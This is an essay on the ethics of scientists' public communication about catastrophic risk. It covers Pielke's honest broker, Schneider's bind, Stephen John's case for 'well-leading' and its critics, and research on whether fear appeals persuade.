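Pielke accepts that scientists may campaign. In Pielke (2007), in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, the closing chapter of his book *The Honest Broker*, he wrote that advocates have "a noble role in any democracy". His complaint was that this role was crowding out the others. He described four, which he regards as ideal types, and the engineer could take any of them:

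- As a pure scientist, she publishes her simulations and leaves others to use them or not.
- As a science arbiter, she answers factual questions from the town council, such as whether the dam would survive a flood of a given height, and offers no opinion on what to do.
- As an issue advocate, she argues for demolition, and so tries to narrow the town's choice to the option she prefers.
- As an honest broker of policy alternatives, she sets out demolition, reinforcement, moving people away and doing nothing, with the likely cost and risk of each. She may add options that nobody had considered.

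In *SERIES*, a later newsletter series about the book, Pielke doubts that pure scientists exist, except perhaps for a beginning graduate student whose funder wants nothing in return. He compares the honest broker to a travel website, which lists the available flights without telling anyone where to go.

The roles rest partly on two views of democracy, which a reviewer in American Scientist explains. In the one Pielke named after James Madison, politics is a contest between interest groups, and scientists lend their knowledge to one group or another like any other advocates. He named the other after the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who thought experts should clarify the options so that decision-makers can choose among them.

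Which role fits depends on the problem. According to *honest broker* (2009), a blog summary of the book, the two more detached roles fit only when people share the same goals and the link between causes and effects is simple. Pielke contrasts an approaching tornado with a national policy on abortion. Everyone in the tornado's path wants to survive, so a meteorologist who says where it is heading gives them nearly all they need. On abortion, people who agree on every medical fact can still want opposite laws. When values conflict and the facts are also uncertain, Pielke leaves scientists a choice between advocate and broker, according to 4S's *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*. Its example of an advocate is the climatologist James Hansen, who said that the world needs nuclear energy to solve the climate crisis.

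Campaigners tend to treat a catastrophe like a tornado, where everyone wants the same outcome and the facts can settle what to do. Brokers treat it more like abortion, where people can agree on the facts and still disagree about what to do. Each is partly right. Nobody wanted a nuclear winter, just as nobody wants a tornado. But people who feared it equally could still disagree about whether fewer weapons or stronger deterrence would better prevent a war, and Sagan's argument about a warhead threshold did not resolve that disagreement.

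### Advocacy that passes for science

Pielke is most critical of a fifth role, the "stealth issue advocate", who presents a policy preference as a scientific finding. The engineer would be one if she told the council, while speaking as a science arbiter, that the data require demolition. Her opponents would then have to attack her data, even if their disagreement was about money. The residents might never learn that they had a choice. Scientists often take on this role without noticing. In a review of the book, Adler explains that such advocates weaken public confidence in scientific objectivity.

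This was partly true of the nuclear winter campaign. Martin found that those who stressed the worst consequences consistently adopted "the mantle of science", and a few of them also spelled out what the science meant for policy. Sagan was mostly an open advocate, since he argued at length, and under his own name, for the cuts he proposed.

Institutions can be stealth advocates as well. *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, a review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, reports that Pielke accuses the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, of stealth advocacy for slipping assumptions into its analysis. The panel's motto is that its reports are relevant to policy but do not prescribe it.

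### Neutral lists and the effects of silence

The charge against the IPCC is also a problem for Pielke. He thinks a single scientist can rarely be an honest broker, because nobody knows everything relevant and everyone has biases, so he recommends committees with recognised authority and good connections to policymakers. The IPCC fits that description about as well as any body in the world. If its reports contain hidden preferences, other committees' reports probably will too.

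Malik, Ford and Hamidi (2026), in *A critique of climate objectivity in the context of global injustice*, explain why a neutral list is so hard to write. Many assessments of climate policy rely on economic models that weigh costs against benefits and assume continued economic growth. Proposals for the rich to consume less then get little attention or drop off the list, though nobody has openly rejected them. Such models also need a discount rate, which sets how much a loss in the distant future counts today, and a high rate makes almost any precaution look like poor value. With the dam, too, somebody has to decide whether "do nothing" belongs on the list and whether the costs include the grief of families who must leave their homes.

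This objection is sound, but some lists are still better than others. The town is better able to disagree with an engineer who sets out four options and states her assumptions than with one who sets out a single option. Brokers can be clearly less partial than advocates, and that is enough to make them useful.

If an engineer doesn't warn a community about an unsafe dam, people will go on building houses below it. Malik and colleagues call scientists' silence a form of complicity when they could speak with authority. Some of the scientists Messling and colleagues interviewed had noticed that keeping quiet didn't make them look neutral, and one had been accused of siding with the other camp by saying nothing.

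This objection does not apply to Pielke's honest broker, though, who would say that the dam may burst. Malik and colleagues describe Pielke as holding that advocacy compromises neutrality, but he calls advocacy fundamental to a healthy democracy and tells his students that he does not care which role they choose, so long as it isn't stealth advocacy. The objection has more force against the pure scientist. It also has some force against any broker who is short of time, because a committee may need years to list the options and the disaster may come sooner.

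### Knowing the danger and choosing the remedy

The most serious objection to the campaigner is that understanding how soot blocks sunlight does not teach an astronomer how to prevent a war. Sagan's own article illustrates this. He admitted that his findings could be used to argue for new weapons as well as for fewer. Accurate warheads of one to ten kilotons that burrow underground would start few fires, and several thousand of them might not cause a nuclear winter. He expected his findings to lead to calls for such weapons, which he opposed because they would be ideal for a first strike and would alarm the other side. He may well have been right, but this was a judgement about military strategy, and his knowledge of planetary atmospheres gave him no special authority on that subject.

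Fossen draws the same distinction between warning of a problem and demanding a particular response to it. Even Oreskes, who wants scientists to speak up, says they should hold back outside the area they know closely. In practice the line is hard to maintain. Several of the scientists interviewed by Messling and colleagues said that audiences cannot tell where a speaker's expertise ends, and that a scientist who says she is speaking only as a citizen still sounds like an expert.

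Campaigners can also misjudge why people have not acted. Messling and colleagues describe a scientist who presents her research to policymakers without recommending anything, but believes that it makes some change of policy obvious. When the policy stays the same, she concludes that they did not understand the research and explains it again. She may be right, but they may also have understood it and decided that other things mattered more. In that case, her further explanations are a campaign, even if she doesn't call them one.

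Fossen uses an example from the philosopher John Stuart Mill to explain how far a duty to warn extends. If a bridge is unsafe, a small sign beside it isn't enough, because an inattentive traveller may miss it. But a traveller who understands the danger and decides to cross anyway has been duly warned. Fossen argues that scientists should be more insistent when people have not really considered a warning, and when the harm would be severe, irreversible or borne by others. A catastrophe meets all the conditions about harm, so his test gives campaigners considerable freedom to press their warnings, though it still allows the public to consider a warning and reject it.

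Fossen goes further than Oreskes. He thinks academics of every discipline may join climate protests as academics, because vested interests have spent decades discrediting scientists' warnings. He adds that the argument does not automatically extend to other subjects, such as nuclear weapons.

Schneider, who campaigned for most of his career, warned his Stanford audience that being an advocate is "not cost free", because politicians will assume that a scientist who advocates is suppressing contrary evidence, as they would. He proposed that a responsible advocate should learn to see her own values by listening to colleagues, give explicit probabilities, label speculation as such, and never hype. He admitted that frightened people may be more likely to act but still ruled out using fear, a much stricter position than the one he gave *Discover* in 1989.

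### A scale from science to advocacy

Most public statements by scientists fall somewhere between Pielke's roles. In 2014 the climate scientist Simon Donner, starting from Schneider's bind, proposed a continuum from science to advocacy instead. As Messling and colleagues describe it, a statement moves towards advocacy as the speaker's worldview, scientific uncertainty and professional risk play a larger part in it. The statement that humans are warming the climate rests on strong evidence and lies near the science end, while a call for a particular policy based on the speaker's economic preferences lies near the advocacy end. Donner advised scientists to examine their own judgements critically, use research on communication, and choose a place on the continuum that suits them.

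The scale helps a speaker notice when she has moved from describing a risk to recommending a response. In one interview she can easily go from "the dam could burst" to "the town should do something about the dam" to "the town should demolish the dam". On this view, stealth advocacy means misrepresenting where on the scale one's statements fall.

The scale measures advocacy, not honesty, although Schneider's bind can lead people to read it as running from honesty to effectiveness. An engineer who says "I want this dam demolished, and here are the weak points in my case" is advocating strongly and is entirely honest. An engineer who reports the burst but leaves out the poor data on the rock misleads the town, even though she recommends nothing.

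### The 2024 exchange on neutrality

In 2024 Ulf Büntgen, a geographer at Cambridge, wrote in the journal *npj Climate Action* that he was concerned by climate scientists becoming activists, because scholars "should not have a priori interests in the outcome of their studies". He also objected to activists who pretend to be scientists. Varsity, a Cambridge student newspaper, reported his fear that this would diminish the whole field's credibility, and that an English professor at the university had responded by defending protest.

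Christel van Eck, Lydia Messling and Katharine Hayhoe replied in the same journal. They called value-free science both unattainable and undesirable, and wanted scientists to be open about the values behind their advocacy. (Van Eck and Messling later published the interviews with 47 climate scientists, in which they took no position on which kinds of advocacy are acceptable.)

The climate modeller Gavin Schmidt (2024), in *Science is not value free*, took their side. He asked whether a doctor working on a vaccine should not want it to work. In his account, advocacy concerns what people should do, so it needs both science, which describes what is, and values, which supply what ought to be. He also objected to Büntgen's standard and the charge of stealth advocacy because every scientist has values, so an opponent who dislikes a result can always find some and dismiss the work. Scientists who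 hide their values are therefore easier to discredit than those who state them, because hidden values can be exposed.

Schmidt is right that wanting an outcome does not by itself spoil a study. The vaccine researcher wants success, and runs a blind trial because she does. But his reply answers Büntgen's sentence about interests better than it answers the underlying worry about what happens when scientists campaign. An ideal can also be worth aiming at even if nobody fully reaches it.

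Tim Palmer, a climate physicist, made the sharpest reply to Schmidt, in the comments below his post. He agreed that scientists should be open about their value judgements, but said that striving for value-free science is possible and very desirable. Some modellers, he wrote, hide the biases of their climate models, perhaps because they fear that admitting them would weaken the political effect of the results. Funders then don't learn that the models need improving. This is an insider's account, not a measurement, but it describes how campaigning could damage the science itself, even if scientists state their values openly.

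Palmer also offered a test for telling scientific statements from value judgements. That cutting greenhouse gas emissions is necessary to reduce the risk of extreme weather and rising seas is a scientific statement, while "we must therefore reduce our emissions" is a value judgement. Palmer agrees with that judgement, but would rather scientific academies did not make it on his behalf. The test is good but not quite enough for an honest broker, who would also ask whether other measures, such as reflecting sunlight away from the Earth, could reduce some of the same risks.

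Anguelovski, Corbera and colleagues (2025), in *The activism responsibility of climate scientists and the value of science-based activism*, objected that Büntgen had defined neither "science" nor "activism". They argued that scientists have a responsibility to engage in activism because their expertise places them well to change policy, and that civic groups are more credible when they use evidence. Malik and colleagues replied to Büntgen in 2026 with similar arguments. The objection about definitions is fair, and it applies to much of the exchange. "Activism" can mean explaining one's results to a parliament, joining a march or blocking a road, and a person may reasonably approve of one and object to another.

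### Questions that evidence could settle

Part of the dispute is about values. A scientist who thinks misleading people is wrong, whatever it achieves, will not change her mind because a survey shows that it works. But both sides also rely on claims about how people behave, and several of these claims correspond to terms in the campaigner's formula.

One question is whether experts on catastrophe tend to set its probability, p, too low or too high. If Sagan's list of past nuclear surprises is typical, leaning towards the worse forecast would be justified. If Palmer's modellers are typical, and researchers with a cause hide the faults in their methods, audiences should be more suspicious of campaigners' figures.

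Campaigners who leave out their doubts assume that caveats make people stop listening. In Palmer's experience, though, undecided people are more likely to believe a scientist who gives them the facts with the uncertainties and lets them draw their own conclusions. It is also unclear whether fear leads people to act. Sagan himself thought that most people respond to the prospect of nuclear war by putting it out of their minds, since there seems to be nothing they can do about it.

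The harm done by warning depends on whether scientists lose trust when they campaign, or when the disaster they warned of does not happen. Büntgen expects credibility to suffer, while Messling and colleagues cite surveys and experiments in which it mostly did not. It also matters whether listeners can tell a warning from a recommendation. If they can, an engineer may say that a dam could burst and then add, as a citizen, that she would like it demolished. Otherwise, they will take both statements as her professional judgment.

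## How much a scientist may simplify or leave out

Scientists giving interviews cannot wait for researchers to settle those questions. They have to choose which doubts to leave out, because nobody can mention them all. Schneider thought a speaker who prepared properly could be both effective and honest, and he worked out some ways to do it. Other writers have since asked for more openness than he did, and one philosopher has argued for much less.

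### Loaded dice

In *The Greenhouse Effect and the U.S. Summer of 1988*, Schneider asked for metaphors that the public can grasp and that don't do "too much damage" to complicated science. His climate dice do this well because the metaphor is based on real statistics. His die has 40 cold faces out of 120 if it is fair and 30 if it is loaded. Suppose somebody thinks the two equally likely and then lives through a summer that isn't cold. A fair die gives such a summer two times in three and a loaded one three times in four, so her confidence that the die is loaded should rise from 50 per cent to about 53. If the next summer is cold, it should drop to about 46. So neither a hot 1988 nor a cold 1989 should have changed her mind much.

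Thirty summers might not be enough either. A fair die gives ten cold ones on average, but more than a quarter of the time it gives eight or fewer, which is about what a loaded die would give. (Climate scientists can do better than this, since they have many regions to watch and a physical theory to go on.)

A listener doesn't need this arithmetic. The phrase "loaded dice" conveys both uncertainty and urgency, because it implies that a single summer may be chance and that the odds are getting worse.

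The metaphor does leave out another uncertainty, since nobody in 1988 knew how many faces of the dice the greenhouse effect would replace. Schneider partly allowed for this in his editorial, where dry faces replace wet ones only if some model's projections prove true. A speaker on television could cover it in one more sentence: "We think the dice are loaded, but we disagree about how heavily."

Curry distrusts this approach. She says that metaphors won't help technically minded critics who want to examine the evidence, that scientists can now use blogs to bypass the mass media, and that the motive seems to be winning political support rather than spreading understanding. She is right about the critics. But a campaigner who wanted only support would have let people go on believing that the heat of 1988 proved his case, and the dice metaphor corrects that belief.

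### A ladder of texts

Schneider recommended longer writings, from editorials to articles to books, that include more of the caveats at each step. In his reply to Simon, he pointed readers to a journal article and two books of his own. Curry disagrees with him about much else but fully agrees with this recommendation.

The ladder helps reporters, officials and opponents, who have a reason to read the longer versions, but it does little for the millions who read only the shortest. Sagan's ladder in 1983 went from *Parade* to *Foreign Affairs* to the paper in *Science*. A reader who went on to the longer versions would have found out about the thousand warheads, but most of *Parade*'s readers presumably never read them. The short version therefore has to be sound by itself. One way to check is to ask whether somebody who goes on to read the long version would only learn more, or would have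 to take back what she had concluded. The dice pass this test, but Sagan's 100-megaton war fails it, because a reader who found out about the thousand warheads would have to change her conclusion.

### Keeping the odds apart from the choice

Schneider also wanted scientists to keep "what can happen" and "what are the odds" separate from "what to do". He applied this even to deciding when the evidence is good enough to act on. In 1988 some people thought the evidence was already strong enough to require action, while others wanted to resolve more uncertainties first. He called both positions value judgements that no experiment could test.

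Schneider gave a good demonstration in 2010, shortly before his death, on an Australian television programme that Curry quotes. A man in the audience said he would like to hear climate scientists "admit some doubt". Schneider answered that it would be irresponsible to leave out either the better cases or the worst ones, and that scientists should report the risk without judging whether it justifies precautions. He then said that he wouldn't take a 10 per cent risk with the planet's life support system, and that this view came from his personal values.

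He also wanted scientists to say how confident they were in the odds they gave. Schneider (2010) told a committee of the US Congress that scientists could best help policymakers by attaching an agreed degree of confidence to each important conclusion. In a study of Schneider, the communication scholar Chris Russill counts among Schneider's lessons that scientists should explain how they reached a conclusion as well as announcing it.

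### Five principles for uncertain science

Schneider left each scientist to find her own balance. Keohane, Lane and Oppenheimer (2014), in *The ethics of scientific communication under uncertainty*, wanted such choices to follow principles, and they proposed five. The engineer whose dam burst in one simulation out of ten might apply them like this:

- Honesty: she says nothing that she believes to be false, and doesn't arrange true statements so as to give a false impression.
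- Precision: she says "one simulation in ten" and not "a real risk".
- Audience relevance: she tells families how deep the water would be at their houses, and leaves the stresses in the concrete for other engineers.
- Process transparency: she explains that the figure comes from simulations, and who has checked them.
- Specification of uncertainty about conclusions: she adds that she has poor data on the rock, so the true chance could be well above or below one in ten.

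Keohane and his co-authors hold that some of the principles matter in themselves, while others are only means to an end and may be traded off against each other. Honesty seems the clearest example of a principle that matters in itself. The engineer can reasonably leave out her reviewers' names to make room for the depth of the water. She can't so easily leave out the rock, because a town that hears "one in ten" without it will think the figure is more certain than it is.

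Their main case is a warning that was too weak. When the IPCC projected sea-level rise in its Fourth Assessment, scientists were very unsure whether the ice sheets of Greenland and West Antarctica might disintegrate. The panel therefore reported incomplete values, and some readers may have underestimated the danger. Here caution about an uncertain process left out something alarming, whereas critics of campaigning scientists usually suspect them of hiding doubts that would calm people down. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* describes how expert knowledge can be worse than useless if it makes people too confident, or if experts are so hesitant that somebody else's overstated claim pushes theirs aside.

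### Stephen John's case against openness

All these proposals assume that more openness gives people a truer picture. In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018), the philosopher Stephen John denies that scientists have any basic duty to be sincere, open, honest or transparent, and thinks it is dangerous to say they do.

He starts from the way in which people who can't check the science come to believe it. They rely, usually without noticing, on two premises:

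- The sociological premise: scientific institutions work well enough that the best explanation of why scientists make a claim is that it meets scientific standards.
- The epistemological premise: if a claim meets scientific standards, I should accept it.

People who reject climate science usually accept scientific standards but deny the sociological premise, because they think scientists make climate claims for money or politics.

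John argues that the public judges the sociological premise by a false picture of science. Many people think, for example, that a good scientist never clings to a theory, although a new theory often needs stubborn supporters until somebody can gather the evidence for it. An outsider who sees the stubbornness and quarrels behind the scenes decides that the institution has failed and rejects a sound claim, so openness makes her beliefs less accurate.

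His main example is "Climategate". In 2009, just before a major climate summit, a large collection of climate scientists' private emails became public. In one, a scientist asked why he should hand over his data "when your aim is to try and find something wrong with it". The political theorist Alfred Moore, replying to John in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust* (2018), agrees that the emails showed nothing like corruption or fraud, and that most of the uproar came from people who misread how scientists talk among themselves. But the reaction to this email is a poor example of such misreading. Checking data means looking for something wrong with it, and an outsider could be bothered by the refusal without holding a false philosophy of science.

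Figdor (2023) explains in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication* that John distinguishes sincerity from honesty. Sincerity means that a speaker's public claims match her private beliefs. On this view, a panel member who disagrees with the panel's finding may still be the right person to announce it, and a scientist with a private hunch that nobody has reviewed should keep it to herself. This is convincing, and it requires little sacrifice, because the dissenting panel member can say "the panel concluded" without misleading anyone.

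John's argument about honesty is much more radical. He accepts that scientists should normally state their uncertainties, but officials and the public want clarity and may take an admission of doubt for incompetence. He thinks that when the strict truth would not get through to people, an institution may say something less than honest if it leads them to beliefs that are in their interest. For example, a climate panel might give a more exact figure than its evidence supports. He calls this "well-leading", as opposed to misleading. He imagines a shepherd who shouts that a pack of wolves is attacking the sheep when there is only one wolf. The townspeople correctly come to believe that the sheep are in danger, and they run to help.

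Well-leading has a limit, which John calls "wishful speaking". By Figdor's account, this means putting forward, for some purpose other than knowledge, claims that are not well established. John later used the idea in *Science, truth and dictatorship* to explain the Lysenko affair, in which the Soviet state promoted a false theory of heredity. The limit matters for warnings of catastrophe. John built his argument around the IPCC, which reports what a whole field has agreed, so its claims are well established before anybody simplifies them. The first nuclear winter paper, however, described its own results as "necessarily imprecise". Even if John is right, his argument would not excuse Sagan's "very low" threshold.

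### Could the speaker admit it?

Moore finds John's argument quite persuasive at first glance, and thinks that experts well-lead all the time. He quotes the economist Dani Rodrik, who says that his colleagues argue freely about trade agreements in seminars but keep the caveats out of public debate, so as not to "provide ammunition to the barbarians". Moore also recalls a 1961 survey in which 90 per cent of doctors said they preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. Some feared, without evidence, that patients would kill themselves.

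His best objection is that well-leading works only while the audience doesn't know about it. So we can test any omission by asking whether the speaker could say what she is leaving out, and why, without spoiling the message. Schneider could have told a reporter that he was skipping the jet stream for lack of time, and his dice comparison would have worked just as well. The shepherd can't admit that there is really only one wolf without undermining his warning. Sagan could hardly have called the effects of a 100-megaton war a great surprise while saying that he was leaving out the number of warheads.

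Well-leading also requires an audience that already trusts the speaker, but the people John worries about are suspicious. If they catch a panel giving false precision, they will have better reason to be suspicious. John admits the strategy can backfire this way.

Moore adds that people usually judge scientists with the help of go-betweens who have looked more closely, such as newspapers, parliamentary inquiries or campaign groups. During the AIDS epidemic, the activist group ACT UP played this role for many patients. AIDS activists also challenged the way scientists ran clinical trials, and Moore thinks such criticism can sometimes improve the science. Go-betweens cannot help people judge scientists or improve the science if scientists hide their doubts from them as well as from the public.

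One argument on John's side comes from the economist Andrea Prat. Prat argued that investors who make fund managers explain their strategies get worse results than investors who look only at the yearly returns, because the managers start doing whatever looks sensible to the client. Moore replies that a sea-level forecast has no equivalent of yearly returns, and its purpose is to let people act before the outcome is known. The same is true of any catastrophe without precedent. The audience can judge the scientist only by her reasoning, so hiding its weak parts does more harm than it would in a field with a track record.

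Figdor, a philosopher and former journalist, thinks John has left out a premise, which is that listeners must also put scientific institutions ahead of the other sources competing for their belief. Somebody can think that scientists follow good standards and do their work properly, and still listen first to a church or a television channel. If so, trust in science may be fragile because people now have so many alternatives, not because they misunderstand science. Openness would then be a way for scientists to regain that priority. Her evidence is that journalists, whom the public never trusted as readily as scientists, have become more open as competition has grown. *The New York Times*, for example, now explains to readers how it gathers and verifies its reports. This shows only that newspapers expect openness to work.

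Her reply to the wolf story is stronger. John condemns wishful speaking because it treats people's beliefs as tools for some other purpose, and Figdor points out that the shepherd does this too, since his aim is to save the sheep. One might add that the townspeople may know what a single wolf can do and prefer to stay in bed, and the lie takes that choice away from them. Joshua Kelsall's *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities* likewise rejects John's view as a form of paternalism.

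John's opponents, however, tend to be too confident that openness builds trust. According to Impact Ethics' *Trust Is Not a Communication Strategy* (2026), institutions that limit transparency to protect trust often lose it. But *Lying increases trust in science* argues that openness raises trust when the news is good and lowers it when the news is bad. It proposes teaching people that science is fallible. John accepts that openness might do this in the long run, but he worries about the short run, in which the climate, for instance, keeps changing. Hugh Desmond saw the same dilemma in the COVID-19 pandemic, when experts who played down uncertainty could get people to change their behaviour but risked turning out to be wrong.

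### Doubt as a reason to act

Schneider's bind and John's argument both depend on an audience that treats doubt as a reason to wait. Russill asks whether this reaction simply reflects how the media work, or whether it arises because precautionary thinking has failed to take hold. Under a precautionary policy, governments act against a serious danger before damage has proved that it is real. A public that thought this way could hear "we may be wrong, and it may be worse" and still support action, so a scientist would have less to gain by hiding the doubt.

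Russill accepts that the dice show why uncertainty doesn't justify waiting, since things may turn out better or worse than expected. But the odds of dice can be calculated, and he argues that climate policy choices also involve other kinds of uncertainty. Schneider dealt with these by using experts' subjective probabilities and statistical methods for revising them. Russill thinks this may let scientists decide questions that ordinary people now judge for themselves. Schneider recognised the tendency towards elitism and accepted it as an unavoidable drawback of facing the problem.

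Russill is also uneasy about using hot summers to win attention. People who respond only after the weather turns bad are waiting for damage, the habit that precaution is supposed to replace. He concludes that Schneider's advice is "a coping strategy for difficult circumstances" and not a new account of how scientists should speak about urgent, uncertain matters.

This description is fair, but a scientist with twenty seconds of airtime still needs a way to deal with the time limit. A precautionary attitude also doesn't settle which precaution to take, as the dispute over nuclear deterrence showed.

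### One warning written three ways

Suppose that a glacier holds back a lake above a town. A team has run five models, which put the chance of a disastrous flood in the next twenty years at 0, 1, 2, 7 and 15 per cent, because they disagree about how fast the ice is melting from below. The average is 5 per cent, though giving the models equal weight is itself a judgement. The team's leader has half a minute on local radio, and could say any of these:

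- Version A: "We are looking at a wall of water that would reach the school in twenty minutes. This valley has to wake up."
- Version B: "There is a 5 per cent chance that the lake will flood the town in the next twenty years."
- Version C: "Picture a bag of twenty marbles, with one red one. If the town draws the red one in the next twenty years, the lake comes down on us. That's our best estimate, but our models disagree. Three of the five found almost no danger, and one found three red marbles. What to spend on protection is for the town to decide, and all our figures are on the council's website."

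Version A may contain no false statements, so it passes the everyday test of not lying, but it fails nearly every other test. It describes what can happen without giving the odds, slips in a demand, and presents the worst case as if it were on its way. It follows only one of the five principles, audience relevance. John's argument doesn't justify it either, because nothing well established supports the impression that a flood is coming.

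Version B gives the odds without recommending a decision, which is much of what Schneider asked for, but it doesn't say that the figure rests on judgement. Keohane and his co-authors would find it relevant and apparently precise, but lacking any account of how the team got the number or how shaky it is. John could defend Version B if the team as a whole stands by 5 per cent and if listeners would mistake the team's disagreement for incompetence. The omission still matters to the council, which might sensibly ignore a 1 per cent risk but build a wall against a 15 per cent one.

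Version C follows all of Schneider's advice and comes close to meeting the five principles, with the details of the method left to the website. It also passes Moore's test, because the leader has nothing to hide. John would worry about listeners who think that real scientists agree and who stop listening at "our models disagree". Experiments would be needed to find out how many listeners do that. Russill might object that the experts still set the odds, and that nobody has told the town that disagreement can be a reason for caution. The leader could add, "With models this far apart, I would build the wall", as long as she says that this is her own view, as Schneider did about his 10 per cent.

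## Do frightening messages persuade?

Version A of the glacier warning, with its wall of water reaching the school, is worth broadcasting only if frightened people are more likely to act. Schneider's "scary scenarios" depend on the same assumption. Psychologists have tested it since the early 1950s by studying fear appeals, which are messages that try to persuade people by describing a threat to them. Most of this research has been on health topics such as smoking and vaccination.

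Some early researchers thought that more fear always persuades more. Others thought that fear helps up to a point, after which people avoid the subject or decide that the message is nonsense. Later theories gave more weight to what people think they can do about the threat.

### Judging the threat, then the remedy

One of the main later theories is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. Moussaoui, Claxton and Desrichard (2021), in *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, explain that in this model a person's reaction depends on how the threat she perceives compares with her sense of efficacy, meaning her belief that a response would work and that she can carry it out. A family living below the engineer's dam would go through these steps after hearing her warning:

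1. They judge the threat. How bad would a flood be (severity), and could it happen to them (susceptibility)? If the danger seems trivial or remote, they lose interest and the warning has no effect.
2. If the danger seems real, they become afraid and judge their efficacy. Would a flood alarm and an escape route save them (response efficacy), and could they manage to get out in time (self-efficacy)?
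3. If they think so, they act on the danger. They buy the alarm and practise the route.
4. If they don't think so, they act on the fear instead. They push the thought away, avoid the news, tell themselves that the dam has stood for sixty years, or decide that the engineer is exaggerating.

Fear drives both the third and fourth steps, so a more frightening message should make people who feel able to protect themselves more likely to do so, and people who feel helpless more determined to ignore the danger.

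### Dangers that no individual can prevent

On this model, fear seems poorly suited to warnings of global catastrophe. A nuclear winter is about as severe as a threat can be, and almost nobody would escape it, but newspaper readers can do very little to prevent one. The model predicts that they will defend themselves against the fear. Sagan similarly said that most people put nuclear war out of their minds.

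However, the prediction depends on what the speaker asks people to do. Readers of *Parade* couldn't dismantle a missile, but any of them could easily vote, write to a senator or tell a pollster that they wanted fewer missiles. The doubt is whether doing so would help. Sagan's "very low" threshold answered part of that doubt, because it implied that a definite cut in the arsenals would end the danger. In the model's terms, it was an efficacy statement. It was also one of his least secure claims, so speakers can be tempted to overstate the remedy as well as the threat.

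The model also suggests that the same warning should work better on people with power, such as Gorbachev, who could act on the danger by cutting his own arsenal.

### What 248 samples show

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles, covering 248 separate samples and more than 27,000 people. In each study, some people received a frightening message and others a milder one or none. Researchers then measured their attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

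The average effect was d = 0.29, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.35. The statistic d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people within a group vary. With d = 0.29, a randomly chosen person who saw the frightening message will be closer to what it recommends than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 58 per cent of the time. If the message had no effect, the figure would be 50 per cent.

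The effect differed between kinds of message and audience:

| Message or audience | Average effect (d) | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Includes an efficacy statement | 0.43 | 92 |
| No efficacy statement | 0.21 | 154 |
| Recommends a one-time action | 0.43 | 82 |
| Recommends a repeated action | 0.21 | 166 |
| Stresses severity and susceptibility | 0.39 | 78 |
| Stresses severity only | 0.23 | 125 |
| University students | 0.34 | 145 |
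| General population | 0.14 | 45 |

The first two contrasts are the clearest, because their confidence intervals don't overlap. Messages that told people they could do something about the threat had roughly double the effect of those that didn't, as the model predicts. But messages without such a statement still had a positive effect on average, so the meta-analysis does not support the stronger claim that they backfire.

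Some individual experiments fit the model very well. In Chu's 1966 study, the effect of the frightening message was 0.36 when efficacy was low, 0.52 when it was medium and 1.71 when it was high. Others don't fit at all. Wurtele and Maddux found in 1987 that a threat had its largest effect, 1.42, on women who got no efficacy message, and almost no effect on women told they were capable of the recommended behaviour. Each of their comparisons included only 40 people, so chance may account for much of this pattern.

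In Tannenbaum and colleagues' meta-analysis, messages that stressed only severity improved attitudes and intentions, but their effect on behaviour was not distinguishable from zero. This matters for warnings of extinction, which tend to stress how terrible the outcome would be while leaving the odds for any one listener vague. A message about breast cancer, by contrast, can stress susceptibility by telling a woman that one in fourteen women will develop the disease and that she runs that risk too.

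They also found no gain from the most extreme messages. In the 21 samples where experimenters compared high with moderate fear, the difference was −0.05, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.24. That interval is too wide to rule out a modest gain or loss. So these experiments don't support turning a moderately frightening account into the worst imaginable one.

### The quarrel over efficacy

Kok, Peters and colleagues (2018) reviewed the same literature in *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence* and reached the opposite conclusion, that it does not support positive effects of fear appeals at all. Three of the five authors had published a meta-analysis in 2013 that found negative effects.

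Critics object mainly to the design of the studies. To test Witte's model properly, an experiment has to vary both threat and efficacy, and measure what people do as well as what they say they intend to do. Few experiments do this. Tannenbaum and colleagues compared messages that happened to include efficacy statements with messages that didn't, which is weaker evidence because the two sets of studies also differ in other ways.

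Much of the argument was about the frightening pictures on cigarette packets. According to *Change of risk behaviour in young people*, Kok's group did not find the positive results of studies on these pictures convincing, because the studies took no account of smokers' self-efficacy, meaning how capable they felt of quitting. Malouff (2018), in *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour?*, identified two premises behind the argument, that no convincing experiment shows fear working on people with low self-efficacy and that smokers have low self-efficacy for quitting. If both are true, the pictures should do nothing or make matters worse.

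White and Albarracín (2018), in *Investigating Belief Falsehood*, replied that fear appeals do change behaviour in laboratory experiments. Albarracín had also co-written the 2015 meta-analysis, so each side was defending its own earlier results. There, messages that stressed both severity and susceptibility changed behaviour, with an interval from 0.24 to 0.63, so Kok's group seems to go too far in denying any positive effect. Its case is stronger for people who feel unable to do anything, which is the test that matters most here. Even on this point the two sides differ less than their titles suggest, since they agree that fear has at best small effects on such people unless somebody also raises their efficacy.

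Moussaoui and colleagues tested the effect of adding practical advice to a warning about health dangers. They assigned 230 people in Mexico and Chile to one of three versions of an online Red Cross course on preventing heart disease, cancer and similar illnesses. One version described only the dangers, another added practical advice after the dangers, and the third gave the advice first. People's intention to change their habits did not differ significantly between the versions.

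This result is only weak evidence against the model, because the trial was too small. In the larger meta-analysis, adding an efficacy statement is associated with an effect about 0.22 larger. A trial would need more than 300 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of that size, and this one had between 67 and 84. Participants who felt more capable tended to have a stronger intention to change, and those who pushed the subject out of their minds tended to have a weaker one. But participants who felt more capable were also more inclined to deny the information, which the model does not predict.

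Vaccination ought to be an easy case for fear appeals, since a person can deal with the threat by getting one or two injections. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (Limbu and Huhmann, 2024) reviewed 54 studies of vaccination messages. Of the 38 that measured intentions to get vaccinated, 18 found that fear significantly raised them, and four found a negligible or negative effect. Eighteen is far more than chance would produce, but still fewer than half. Limbu and Huhmann add that researchers have hardly explored whether such messages lead people to get vaccinated.

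Success also varied by country, with fear raising intentions in seven of the eight Chinese studies but only a third of the American ones. This kind of counting ignores the size of each effect, and a small study can easily miss a real effect. Still, most of the research on catastrophic risk and most of the campaigning covered in this history come from Western countries, where fear raised intentions less often.

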